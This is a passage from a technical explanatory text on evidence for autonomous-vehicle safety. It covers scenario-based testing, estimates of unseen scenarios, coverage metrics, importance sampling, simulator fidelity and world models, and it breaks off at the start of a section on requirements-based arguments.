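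All of this evidence would be most useful for deciding whether to release a system, but it arrives after that decision. Waymo calls its crash data retrospective and says that it decides on each release through a separate safety review. In 2020, when it opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, it drove 74,000 driverless miles there. Under the zero-failure formula, it would have needed 3.9 million to show that it matched human drivers on injuries alone. It had driven millions of miles with a person at the wheel, but those miles count only if someone can work out what the car would have done each time the person took over.

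## Arguing from tested scenarios

A lorry on a road trial may drive for days without meeting a dangerous cut-in, and those days provide little evidence about how it would respond to one. In scenario-based testing, engineers instead list the situations that matter, set them up in simulation or on a track, and run the vehicle through each one many times. If it passes, the maker infers that it will do well in service. This assumes that the scenarios represent what the vehicle will meet there.

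### From a description to a verdict

Engineers describe scenarios at four levels of detail. Zhao and colleagues place two more general levels, functional and abstract, above logical scenarios, which give ranges of values, and concrete scenarios, which fix every value. A functional scenario is written in ordinary language, such as "a car cuts in ahead of the lorry on a motorway". An abstract scenario puts the same description into computer-readable form, with defined terms for lanes, vehicles and manoeuvres.

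Only concrete scenarios can be run, so engineers must choose some from each logical scenario. They can step through the parameter ranges at even intervals, or sample values in proportion to how often they occur in real traffic. Sampling by frequency seldom produces the unlikely combinations that may be the most dangerous, so many teams use an algorithm to search for dangerous combinations instead.

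The search adjusts the parameter values to minimise a number, commonly the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. If the lorry drives at 80 km/h and the car enters 15 metres ahead at 60 km/h, the gap closes at 5.6 metres per second, and the vehicles would touch in 2.7 seconds if neither changed speed. Neurohr and colleagues point out that the search can find only dangers that the chosen parameters influence and the simulator computes accurately. The dangerous values may also lie in separate regions, such as very short gaps in clear weather and longer gaps in fog, and a search that starts in one region may never reach the other.

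The simplest criterion for whether a vehicle passed a test is a threshold, such as a minimum time to collision. PEGASUS, a German research project that did much to establish scenario-based testing, proposed judging each test in four stages: whether the vehicle kept a safe distance, whether it collided, whether it caused the collision, and whether it mitigated the outcome.

The stage about causes is necessary because a search for danger can produce crashes that no vehicle could avoid. Suppose the algorithm makes a car cut in 5 metres ahead at 40 km/h while the lorry is doing 80. Even if the lorry instantly brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of about 10 metres to slow to the car's speed, so it hits the car. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that most methods for generating critical scenarios ignore what the vehicle can physically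 do, and so reject vehicles unfairly. Lenient tests cause the opposite error. For example, if a vehicle can drive through a green light without changing speed, a reckless system will pass the test as easily as a careful one.

Li and colleagues also found that most of the eight openly available autopilots they tested could pass a hard test but fail an easier version of it. Testers save effort by assuming that this does not happen. An autopilot chooses between manoeuvres, such as braking and changing lane, and a slightly easier situation can lead it to choose the wrong one. Passing a test with a gap of 15 metres is therefore weak evidence that an autopilot would pass with a gap of 20 metres.

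### Ten billion cases

The cut-in has had two parameters so far. A realistic version might also include the lorry's speed and load, the road's curvature, slope and grip, the rain, the light, and the position of a third vehicle. That makes ten. If the engineers test ten values of each, the number of concrete scenarios is

10 × 10 × … × 10 = 10¹⁰

or ten billion. At one simulation per second, a single computer would need 317 years. A thousand computers would need about four months, for one logical scenario and one version of the software. An eleventh parameter would raise that to more than three years, and testing 20 values of each of the original ten parameters instead of 10 would multiply the work by about a thousand.

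Testers can save most of this effort by covering every pair of parameter values instead of every full combination. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, each with 100 combinations of values, so there are 4,500 combinations to cover, and each test covers 45 of them. In principle 100 tests could be enough, and in practice a couple of hundred are. The team could report 100% coverage of pairs after running about one fifty-millionth of the cases. But a failure that requires a wet road, low sun and a steep slope together could easily go undetected.

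VV Methods (VVM), the German project that followed PEGASUS, acknowledges in its final position paper (2024) that even if only a manageable number of factors affect safety, their combinations exceed any realistic testing budget. It describes the untested remainder as edge cases that are each improbable but relevant together.

### The probability of failure per scenario

A count of passes gives every scenario equal weight, although the vehicle will meet some of them daily and others once in its life. Zhao and colleagues therefore define the probability of failure per scenario, the chance that the vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from those it will meet in service:

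θ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here x is a concrete scenario, I(x) is 1 if the vehicle fails in it and 0 if it does not, and Op(x) is its probability in the operational profile. The integral adds up the probability of all the scenarios in which the vehicle fails. Grouping them into n logical scenarios turns it into a sum:

θ = θ₁Op₁ + θ₂Op₂ + … + θₙOpₙ

Each θᵢ is the failure probability within one logical scenario, which tests can estimate. Opᵢ, the share of encounters that belong to that scenario, has to come from traffic data. Engineers may test dangerous values far more often than they occur if they then weight each result by its real frequency. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* estimates the harm from failures by multiplying exposure by the probability of a crash and by its consequences, then adding up the products across the ODD.

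The sum is correct only if the logical scenarios include everything the vehicle meets. Suppose a maker's catalogue covers 99.99% of encounters, and the vehicle fails in one in ten million of them. In the uncovered 0.01%, where nobody has prepared it, it fails one time in ten:

| | Share of encounters | Probability of failure | Contribution to θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the catalogue | 99.99% | 1 in 10 million | 0.0000001 |
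| Outside it | 0.01% | 1 in 10 | 0.00001 |

Encounters outside the catalogue contribute 100 times as much risk as those inside it. Judging by the tests, the vehicle would fail once in 10 million encounters, but it will fail about once in 99,000. Making it perfect in every catalogued scenario would cut the total risk by 1%. Extending the catalogue to cover 99.999% of encounters, with the same failure rates inside and outside it, would cut the total risk by 89%.

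If the vehicle failed in only one of every 10,000 encounters outside the catalogue, the result would be reversed, and those encounters would contribute a tenth as much risk as the ones inside it. Showing a failure rate of one in ten million inside the catalogue would take about 30 million tests without a failure, by the same formula as for distance. At the failure rates in the table, all of those tests would address only 1% of the risk.

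### Finding faults and measuring risk

Zhao and colleagues list four questions that testers cannot answer with current practice: when they can stop testing, how much risk remains when they do, whether scenario tests always improve safety more than ordinary driving does, and how the simulator's fidelity affects the risk estimate.

Teams often stop testing when they reach a coverage target. Coverage shows which parts of the test space they have exercised, but it doesn't give the probability of a crash. In the example above, a team could cover its whole catalogue and still be wrong about the risk by a factor of 100. Zhao and colleagues think the decision to stop should depend on the remaining risk, so a team has to estimate that risk before it can decide when to stop.

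On finding faults, they adapt a model from software engineering. Suppose the vehicle has a single fault, which spoils a fraction q of real encounters, and the engineers remove it completely if any test exposes it. After t encounters in ordinary traffic, the fault survives with probability (1 − q)ᵗ. In scenario-based testing, it survives with probability

(1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ

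where tᵢ is the number of tests in logical scenario i and dᵢ is the chance that one of them exposes the fault. Some invented numbers show how the comparison can go either way. A team has 10,000 tests and can either drive through 10,000 random encounters or run 100 tests in each of 100 logical scenarios:

| Where the fault lies | Chance that driving finds it | Chance that scenario tests find it |
|---|---|---|
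| In a rare scenario (1 in 10,000 encounters), where the vehicle fails 5% of the time | 5% | 99% |
| In a common scenario (half of all encounters), where it fails 0.1% of the time | 99% | 10% |

Driving would include only about one encounter of the rare kind, whereas catalogue testing would always include 100. For the common scenario, catalogue testing is worse because 99% of its tests cover other scenarios. If the tests are spread evenly across n scenarios, and a test and a real encounter in the same scenario are equally likely to expose the fault, catalogue testing is more likely to find the fault when its scenario makes up less than 1/n of real encounters. The common fault also causes 100 times as many failures in service, so a team that relied on the catalogue alone could fix the rare fault, miss the common one and leave nearly all of the risk.

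If a fault affects all scenarios alike, as a general weakness in perception might, the catalogue helps only if its tests are more likely than a random encounter to expose the fault. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better.

Their model divides all possible traffic among the logical scenarios. It therefore leaves out faults like the one involving the lorry with ladders, for which dᵢ is zero in every listed scenario, and these are the worst case for a catalogue.

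### Estimating what nobody has seen

The maker in the worked example needs to know the size of the 0.01%. Biologists face a similar problem when they ask how likely the next animal on an island is to belong to a species they have not yet recorded. The usual estimate, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed out of their wartime codebreaking, is very simple:

probability that the next observation is of a new class ≈ n₁ / n

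where n is the number of observations and n₁ the number of classes seen exactly once. Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2025), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, derive it by leaving out one observation at a time. An observation would have been a surprise, given all the others, only if nothing else in its class turned up. The fraction of observations that would have been surprises is therefore n₁/n, and it serves as the estimate for the next one.

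Suppose a company records 10,000 motorway encounters and sorts them into 60 classes, five of which (such as a horse box on its side or a car reversing on the hard shoulder) appear only once. The estimated share of encounters that will be of a kind the company has never recorded is 5/10,000, or about one in 2,000. That is five times the uncovered share in the worked example. Not every new class is hazardous, so the share of encounters involving unlisted hazards is probably lower.

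Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the estimate's mean squared error is at most 5/(n − 2) for any distribution, and they cite a sharper bound of 1/n. For 10,000 encounters, the sharper bound allows a typical error of one percentage point, which is 20 times the estimate itself. The actual error will usually be much smaller, because the bound has to hold for every possible mix of traffic. But to guarantee a typical error of at most 0.01 percentage points, the size of the gap in the worked example, a company would need 100 million encounters. The formula also gives zero if no class appears exactly once, which is not a credible estimate for a public road.

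The formula also requires independent observations from one unchanging distribution. Traffic recordings break this requirement, which makes the estimate too low. If the recording vehicle passes the overturned horse box in a queue and logs four encounters with it, the class no longer counts as seen once, and the estimate drops. The company can reduce this problem by counting each incident once, but that doesn't correct for recording only in summer or on only two motorways.

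Good and Turing's formula predicts only the next observation, but a fleet in service will have millions of encounters. Chatterjee and colleagues explain that forecasts of how many new classes will appear become unstable once the future sample is as large as the past one. Small changes in the counts then produce very large changes in the forecast.

A related method treats completeness as a coupon collector's problem, in which a collector keeps buying packets until the set is complete. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that Hauer and colleagues proposed in 2019. The analyst supposes that one more, unseen category exists, chooses a probability for it because the data don't determine one, and calculates how many recordings would be needed to be confident of having seen every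 category at least once. For the new category alone, 95% confidence takes about 30,000 recordings if it makes up one encounter in 10,000, and about 3 million if it makes up one in a million.

Assuming one missing category is also optimistic. Suppose there are a thousand missing categories, each with a probability of one in ten million, which together make up the 0.01%. In 30,000 recordings the company would expect about three surprises, probably all different, and adding all three to the catalogue would close 0.3% of the gap. The Good-Turing estimate would still be about right, at 3/30,000 or 0.01%, so the company could know the size of the gap but be unable to do much about it. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if hazards are distributed like this, finding enough of the unknown ones before release may be economically infeasible.

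### Who chooses the classes

All these estimates are based on counts of classes, so they depend on how people define a class. If all cut-ins form one class, the company will soon have seen it thousands of times, but if classes are as narrow as a cut-in by a motorcycle in fog at dusk, most will be rare and many will be missing.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. They counted a state as poorly supported if it appeared fewer than a set number of times. Sorting 1,533 short recordings by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78, with a larger share of the probability in poorly supported states at each step. At a still finer level, about 95% of the probability lay in states seen fewer than five times. The mechanism is arithmetical and applies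 to any recordings, including driving data. Pal and colleagues note that merging states can only lower the measured share, so a coarse description gives a lower bound on it.

Roßberg and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they trained a neural network to group recordings from German motorways into categories. They set the number of categories in advance. More categories can describe the traffic more accurately, but the analyst needs more data before calling the catalogue complete.

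### Attempts to argue that a catalogue covers the road

A coverage percentage does not account for scenarios missing from the list it is measured against. For example, *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) defines coverage as the number of scenario classes observed divided by the number in the classifier. If the modellers left a class out of the classifier, it is missing from both numbers and does not affect the percentage.

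de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, propose several measures and try them on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways with more than 40,000 kilometres of driving. One measure checks categories of scenario, such as "cut-in", against tags that describe the ODD, such as "lorry" or "vehicle at left":

coverage = (1 / (n × |L| × |C|)) × Σ min(n, N(L, C))

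L is the set of tags, C is the set of categories, and N(L, C) is the number of recorded scenarios that combine a given tag with a given category. The sum runs over all combinations, and n is the number of examples wanted for each. The 18 tags and 10 categories gave 180 combinations, and the recordings contained at least 12 examples of each, so coverage was 100% for n = 10.

Another of their measures, the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario, came to about 75%. In the remaining quarter, no surrounding vehicle was doing anything that the ten categories described. When the researchers considered adding an eleventh category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" (the ego vehicle is the one under study), the figure rose to 100% without any new data. The 75% was useful because it led the researchers to look at what they had left out. The 100% is much less informative because,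 as de Gelder and colleagues observe, a catalogue with just two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also score 100%.

The recordings also limit the analysis, because every road user in it is a car or a lorry. A ladder in the lane would have no tag or category, so its absence would not lower any score. De Gelder and colleagues add that ODD coverage includes only the conditions the vehicle was designed for, and nobody can yet measure how well those match the conditions it will meet.

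Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024), in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, distinguish coverage from completeness, which others conflate. Coverage is the degree to which a set of values represents the ODD. A scenario concept is either complete or incomplete, depending on whether its categories capture all the driving situations relevant to the use in question. They argue for completeness in Goal Structuring Notation. For each step, they state a counter-hypothesis, such as "base scenarios are incompletely defined", and look for evidence that would confirm or refute it. A base scenario is an elementary relation between the vehicle and one other road user, such as following.

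They tried this on 13,499 recorded trajectories from four urban junctions. Their rules found 59,253 base scenarios, and every second of the recordings belonged to at least one. New types of base scenario appeared less often as the data grew, which suggests that the list of types was close to saturation for those four junctions.

Glasmacher and colleagues anticipate the objection about chosen descriptions better than most. They require rules that define things by what they are, because a division into "vehicles" and "non-vehicles" would cover everything and could never reveal a gap. A strange enough event would then fit no rule and show up as a gap. This works for the movements of road users. But a second of driving counts as described if one base scenario applies to it, so a car following another past a fallen ladder would be classed as "following". The ladder would not show up as a gap,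 because the rules cover only trajectories and it has none. They also assume a system that responds only to trajectories, and leave perception out. They acknowledge that four junctions are far from enough for a realistic ODD.

VV Methods makes the boldest claim, that its minimal set of "core scenarios" is a "valid, sufficiently complete, relevant image of the ODD". It derives this set using a model from PEGASUS that sorts everything in a scenario into six layers: the road, roadside structures, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, the weather and digital information. The project argues that it has a method for describing the elements of the ODD sufficiently completely, that it has a formal proof that the method can generate a sufficiently complete model, and that a validation step on real roads will show that no new scenario turns up.

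A formal proof can show that the core scenarios include every combination of the elements in the model, but not that the model includes every relevant element found on real roads. The six layers have a place for lost cargo, for example, but a team can still leave it out. The validation step is the strongest part of the case because it can show that the catalogue is incomplete. If the team fixes its catalogue, then records 100,000 independent and representative encounters and finds that all of them fit, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.003% of encounters do not fit. With a failure rate of one in ten outside the catalogue, the risk from those encounters could still be up to 30 times the risk inside it in the worked example.

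The project's list of unfinished work includes methods for combining the estimated risks of many scenarios into one for the whole ODD, which is the sum that Zhao and colleagues wrote down. Without that sum, "sufficiently complete" has no stated threshold, and two assessors could disagree about the same catalogue with no way to settle it.

ISO 34502, the 2022 international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, limits the safety claim to scenarios that are reasonably foreseeable and in which a collision is reasonably preventable. The UN's regulation for automated lane keeping has a similar limit. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes how a manufacturer might apply such a limit, using traffic statistics to decide which scenarios are foreseeable and comparing the vehicle with a competent human driver to decide which collisions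 are preventable. Researchers are still studying how to quantify what such a driver could prevent.

The limit is a fair way to decide what a maker can be blamed for. The lorry company could not use it to excuse the ladder, since anyone who has driven on motorways knows that things fall off vans. The limit is a weaker way to judge risk. If it is set at one encounter in a million, a thousand different events that each happen once in ten million encounters all count as unforeseeable, but together they make up the same 0.01% of encounters as before. The statistics also come from recordings that somebody has sorted into categories, so what counts as foreseeable still depends partly on how events are described.

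### Generating rare scenarios

Engineers can try to invent rare events instead of waiting for them to appear in recordings. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, October 2026) describes a system that does this for autonomous machines in general, using language models small enough to run on a laptop. One model reads the requirements and descriptions of the machine and its environment, then writes a scenario as structured text. A second model criticises the draft for lack of realism and other faults, and the first revises it. A simulator runs the scenario and scores it. The system then either varies scenarios that proved to be edge cases or tries something new. Afterwards it groups the results to identify what triggered each failure, so that the safety case can refer to these triggers. In simulation, the system found more edge cases and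 hazards than the baseline generators.

Hodge and colleagues review several alternatives. Reinforcement learning can adjust scenarios in response to the vehicle's behaviour, but it needs a lot of training and has no general knowledge of the world. Some teams use language models to turn crash reports into simulations, but these simulations cover only events that have already caused a crash. Other teams use language models to study a vehicle's past failures and retrieve similar scenarios from a database.

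Language models are promising here because of their general knowledge. An algorithm that varies ten parameters will never produce a ladder if none of the ten describes one. A language model has been trained on text about ladders on motorways and may propose one even if the company's documents never mention lost cargo. This partly answers the objection that a catalogue is only as good as the description behind it. However, the description limits the scenarios again at the next step, because each one has to be expressed in a format that the simulator accepts, with objects that it contains. Hodge and colleagues mention an earlier system whose users may have to make up for missing objects by hand. Their own system starts from the requirements and the description of the environment, and they acknowledge that an ODD specification may not capture every possible scenario.

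Generated scenarios also come without frequencies. If the system produces 500 scenarios in which the lorry fails, engineers can investigate them, and fixing the failures may prevent deaths. But to estimate the remaining risk, they would need Op(x) for each scenario, and there are hardly any recordings of events this rare from which to estimate it. Good-Turing estimates don't help either, because the scenarios are not random draws from traffic. A generator may stop finding failures because none remain, or because it can't produce the scenarios that would reveal them.

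## What simulation adds and what it assumes

Most scenario tests run in simulation, where crashes injure no one and many tests can run at once. Waymo (2026) announced in February that its software had driven billions of miles in simulation, compared with nearly 200 million driverless miles on real roads. RAND's 11 billion miles would no longer be a serious obstacle if simulated miles counted as much as real ones, but they count only to the extent that the simulator resembles real roads. The developer therefore has to support the claim of resemblance too.

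### Ways of testing virtually

In log replay, engineers feed the software recordings of real drives and see what it would have done. The recordings come from real sensors, so replay tests perception on real rain, glare and dirt. But if the new software brakes earlier than the car that made the recording, the images still show the view from the recording car's position. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed recording cannot capture how a vehicle's actions affect what it observes next. Replay can therefore show that the software missed a pedestrian, but it cannot reliably show whether the car would have hit them.

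Synthetic scenarios solve that problem by modelling the road, the traffic, the sensors and the vehicle's own motion, so that each action changes what follows. They can reveal bad decisions, such as braking late for a cut-in. Some of these tests skip the sensors and give the planning software a perfect list of nearby objects, so they provide no evidence about perception. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, similarly said that a simulator adequate for planning may be unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing.

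Testers can also combine simulation with real parts. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the vehicle's actual computer processes simulated inputs, which can reveal that it responds too slowly. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives on an empty track while its software receives simulated sensor data, so the brakes, steering and tyres are real. Mixed-reality testing also uses real data from the car's cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and inserts virtual objects into it.

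The newest simulators learn their scenes from data. Some reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions so that engineers can send the vehicle along a different path, but the images degrade if that path strays too far from what the cameras captured. Others, called world models, are neural networks that generate sensor data moment by moment in response to what the vehicle does. They can start from a recording, a dashcam video or a written prompt.

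### Oversampling danger

Simulating ordinary traffic is nearly as wasteful as driving in it, because hardly anything happens. Importance sampling avoids this by running dangerous cases more often than they occur and then scaling their results down:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs, and I(xᵢ) is again 1 for a failure (in this case a crash) and 0 otherwise. P is the scenario's probability in the operational profile, and q is its probability in the test.

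Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is a hard cut-in, and the lorry crashes in 2% of those and never otherwise. The true rate is two crashes per million encounters, so a team that simulated ordinary traffic would need 5 million runs to see about ten crashes. If half of the runs are hard cut-ins, 1,000 runs are enough. Hard cut-ins are then 5,000 times as common as in traffic, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash:

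10 × (1/5,000) / 1,000 = 0.000002

The estimate is the same and about equally precise, for a 5,000th of the work.

The method saves effort only on dangers that the team chose to oversample. Suppose the lorry also crashes once in a million ordinary encounters, which raises the true rate to three per million. The 500 ordinary runs will almost never include such a crash, so the team will nearly always report two per million. About one such study in 2,000 will include the crash, and its estimate will jump to about 2,000 per million. The estimate is "unbiased", meaning that its average over many studies is correct, but nearly every team that ran a single study would underestimate the risk by a third.

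Choosing q is hard when a scenario consists of many vehicles that each make a decision every tenth of a second. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to do it. The surrounding vehicles behave normally nearly all the time, and the network decides when one of them should do something dangerous, and with what probability. Training on every moment of driving failed because almost none of those moments carried any risk. The researchers therefore deleted the uneventful moments, more than 99% of the total, and joined up the rest.

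For 400 metres of two-lane motorway, ordinary sampling needed 190 million runs to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. Simulation with the trained traffic needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. The tested vehicle crashed in about one run in 300 in the trained traffic, compared with one in 6 million in normal traffic, so each crash was given an average weight of about 1/20,000. After this reweighting, the two methods' estimates agreed within the precision of the experiment, both overall and for each type of crash. The speed-up was smaller for 25-kilometre trips, at about 940 times. It was largest, at more than 100,000 times, when the researchers put a real car among virtual traffic on two test tracks, which needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other.

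*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) extended the same learning method to adaptive test environments. Much of the later work trains simulated traffic to create dangerous situations. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach to generating dangerous scenarios. For example, *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) presents a model that generates starting positions from which the tested vehicle is more likely to cause a collision. The higher collision rate shows that the generator finds weaknesses well, but as with other generated scenarios, there is no estimate of how often these positions occur in real traffic.

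### Why more runs do not close the gap

Feng and colleagues call their estimates "unbiased" only in the sense that they have the same expected value as estimates from their simulation of normal traffic. They argue that this simulation represents the real world because they built it from recorded driving, but it includes only moving vehicles and the shape of the road, and leaves out weather, roadworks and lost cargo. The method also requires q to be above zero for every scenario in which a crash is possible. A ladder in the lane has zero probability in such a simulator, so it would add nothing to the estimated risk after any number of runs.

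P still has to come from traffic data. If hard cut-ins happen once in 2,000 encounters instead of once in 10,000, the estimate in the worked example is too low by a factor of five.

Even when a simulator includes scenarios at the right frequency, its models of sensors and road users may be wrong. If simulated drivers always make room for a merging lorry, the lorry will look safer than it is. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish this kind of false confidence from false alarms, which are simulated failures that would not happen in reality. Repeating the runs reduces random variation but does not correct modelling errors. Getting the same result in a second simulator does not rule these errors out either, because both simulators can share them.

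These objections matter much less when the aim is to find faults. Hodge and colleagues cite work in which even a crude simulator exposed bugs in a robot's navigation. If a simulated lorry hits a simulated car, engineers can inspect the software and repeat the situation on a track. A false alarm wastes only some of their time, but after a simulated pass they have no particular reason to look again.

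### Simulated and real outcomes compared

Hungar's most basic requirement in *Requirements on Simulation for Virtual Assurance of Highly Automated Vehicles* is that a single simulated run should deviate only marginally from its real counterpart. Researchers have rarely tested this for safety outcomes, where it matters most. Of the 235 studies of the reality gap that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 107 compared sensor data or perception, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Sensor comparisons are a poor substitute because a more realistic image may not change how the vehicle drives, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a crash when the vehicle barely stops in time.

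Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did compare outcomes, using a small model car on indoor tracks and a digital copy of both. They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that steered directly from camera images, and the other located obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path around them. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the road:

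| Failed runs | Real | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |

The simulator failed one system that worked in reality and passed two that did not. When given the true positions of the obstacles, the depth-sensor system completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, so the fault lay in perception, which the simulator had made too easy. The simulated car also moved incorrectly, travelling 30% too far for a given throttle and turning left much too tightly. Using the real car corrected the motion, but the camera system still failed every run. Only mixed reality, which kept the real sensor data, matched the real failure counts in every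 case.

The numbers are small. If the depth-sensor system had been equally likely to fail in simulation and in reality, all four failures would have occurred in the real runs about 4% of the time. The simulator's graphics also fell short of photorealistic, and a model car has no suspension or heavy load. The researchers expect full-sized vehicles and industrial simulators to have similar problems, though of a different size.

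### Risk estimation fidelity

To judge a simulator by the risk it predicts, Zhao and colleagues define a measure they call risk estimation fidelity. The maker tests the vehicle in real scenarios drawn from the operational profile and estimates its probability of failure per scenario, θʳ. It then runs comparable scenarios in the simulator and estimates θˢ in the same way. The simulator passes if

Pr( |θˢ − θʳ| < ε ) > 1 − α

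where ε is the tolerated difference and 1 − α is the required confidence. The difference between the estimates has three sources: chance in the real sample, chance in the simulated sample, and the simulator's bias. More data reduces the first two, but only a better simulator reduces the bias.

In the example, a "failure" is a near miss. The vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). With a tolerance of two percentage points, the probability that the two rates match is 83%, below the required 95%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises it to 91%. After improving the simulator, the team gets 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, which just meets the requirement. It then runs 50,000 scenarios and gets a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%.

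That interval describes the vehicle in the simulator, and it does not contain the 3.4% measured on the road. Allowing for the tolerated difference, the real rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 5.0%. The original 500 road scenarios already gave a range of 1.8% to 5.0%, so the 50,000 simulated ones have added nothing to what the maker knows about the overall rate. The maker would need a much smaller tolerance, and therefore many more road tests, to gain from them.

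The problem is worse for crashes. If the true rate is one in ten million, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly include none, and a simulator in which the vehicle could never crash would match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that with very rare failures a small sample can "certify" a simulator that is wrong in the same way as the sample. They also warn that simulated and real failure rates can be close even when the failures themselves differ. In the model-car experiment, for example, the two systems together failed 5 of 13 simulated runs and 4 of 13 real ones on the harder course, but none of the simulated failures matched a real one.

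A mismatch is therefore more informative than a match. It shows that something is wrong with either the simulator or the road sample. After a match, the maker can scale up only if it has other reasons to trust the simulator, such as well-tested physical models. Zhao and colleagues want to combine both kinds of evidence in a Bayesian argument, which they leave to future work. They also suggest treating the two directions of error differently, because a hazard that the simulator misses is far more dangerous than one it wrongly produces. The useful claim would be that the real failure rate is no worse than the simulated one.

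Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use simulation to sharpen a real measurement instead of replacing it. Their method needs pairs, in which the same drive takes place on the road and in the simulator:

corrected average = real average − β × (simulated average on the paired drives − simulated average on other drives)

If the paired drives were unusually easy in simulation, they were probably easy on the road too, and the formula corrects for that. The factor β depends on how closely the real and simulated results vary together. The researchers, most of them at the chipmaker NVIDIA, used 138 real drives through intersections, simulated reconstructions of those drives, and 781 more simulated drives. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation was 0.995, and the method was as precise as 807 real drives would have been without simulation. For a walking robot, the correlation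 was only 0.07, and simulation did not reduce the number of real tests needed until the researchers trained a separate model to predict real results from simulated ones.

This is a sounder use of simulation, since real data correct the simulator's bias, but it does not extend to rare crashes. If none of the 138 drives includes a crash, every real value is zero, so the best β is also zero and the simulator's results drop out of the formula. Luo and colleagues say that their method covers average performance and that the tails need separate work.

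### Situations nobody wrote down

A generative world model is the best answer to the objection that a simulator contains only what its engineers put in. Waymo adapted its model from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large set of videos. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, and a vehicle with furniture balanced precariously on its roof. The last is much like the lorry company's forgotten ladder. Nobody had to program how furniture falls, and Waymo's cars need not have encountered such a vehicle.

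This narrows the gap. But if engineers write the prompts, they will request the hazards they can think of, so the prompts will repeat the old hazard list. They could run the model without prompts, but its output would still be limited by its training.

Simulated scenarios also need evidence of realism beyond how they look. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that scenarios which look realistic may still be unsuitable for testing, for instance because no vehicle could follow the generated paths. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, says one benchmark shows that visual quality is not the same as task success. Waymo's model must also produce lidar data for things the company's lidar has rarely or never scanned. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*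 noted that the model's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

A maker could test the world model's realism directly by choosing 50 kinds of object at random, keeping them out of the model's training data, and driving the vehicle towards each one on a track. The model would generate the same 50 scenes, and engineers would compare what the vehicle did on the track and in simulation, above all whether it stopped. If the two results matched for all 50 objects, the maker could be 95% confident that they would differ for fewer than about 6% of such objects. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend keeping evaluation data separate from training data in this way, and checking how other road users react and whether the simulated sensor outputs are consistent with one another.

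Realistic event frequencies are harder to establish. People film tornadoes more readily than uneventful commutes, so there is no reason to expect a model trained on videos to generate events as often as they happen on roads. Engineers could count the hard cut-ins and wrong-way drivers in unprompted simulations and compare the counts with the fleet's records. A match would give some support to the model's rates for rarer events, but this comparison can't check the rates of events the fleet has never encountered.

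Road data can still put an upper limit on how often strange events occur. Suppose engineers list a thousand of them in advance, and the fleet then drives 200 million miles without encountering any. By the zero-failure formula, they can be 95% confident that the thousand events together occur less than once in 67 million miles. If a well-tested world model shows that one in ten of these encounters ends in harm, the listed events cause harm less than once in 670 million miles. In the earlier bound on unlisted hazards, this means simulation supplies h, the chance of harm, while driving supplies u, the rate of encounters. Neither number covers an event that the engineers left off the list and the model never generated.

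## Arguing from specified requirements

When engineers use road trials, scenario tests or simulations, they infer safety from a sample of the vehicle's behaviour. A requirements-based argument starts instead from what the vehicle has to do. An engineer who knows how hard a car can brake can calculate a safe speed for a blind corner without driving round it at every speed. If the calculation and its assumptions are right, the same method also works for corners that nobody has tried.

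### From hazards to tests

The usual model is ISO 26262, the standard for faults in car electronics. For an ADS, the process runs roughly like this:

1. Describe what the vehicle does and its ODD.
2. Identify the hazards and rate them.
3. Set a safety goal for each hazard.
4. Specify how the vehicle must behave to achieve the goals.
5. Divide that behaviour into requirements on the sensors, software, brakes and other components.
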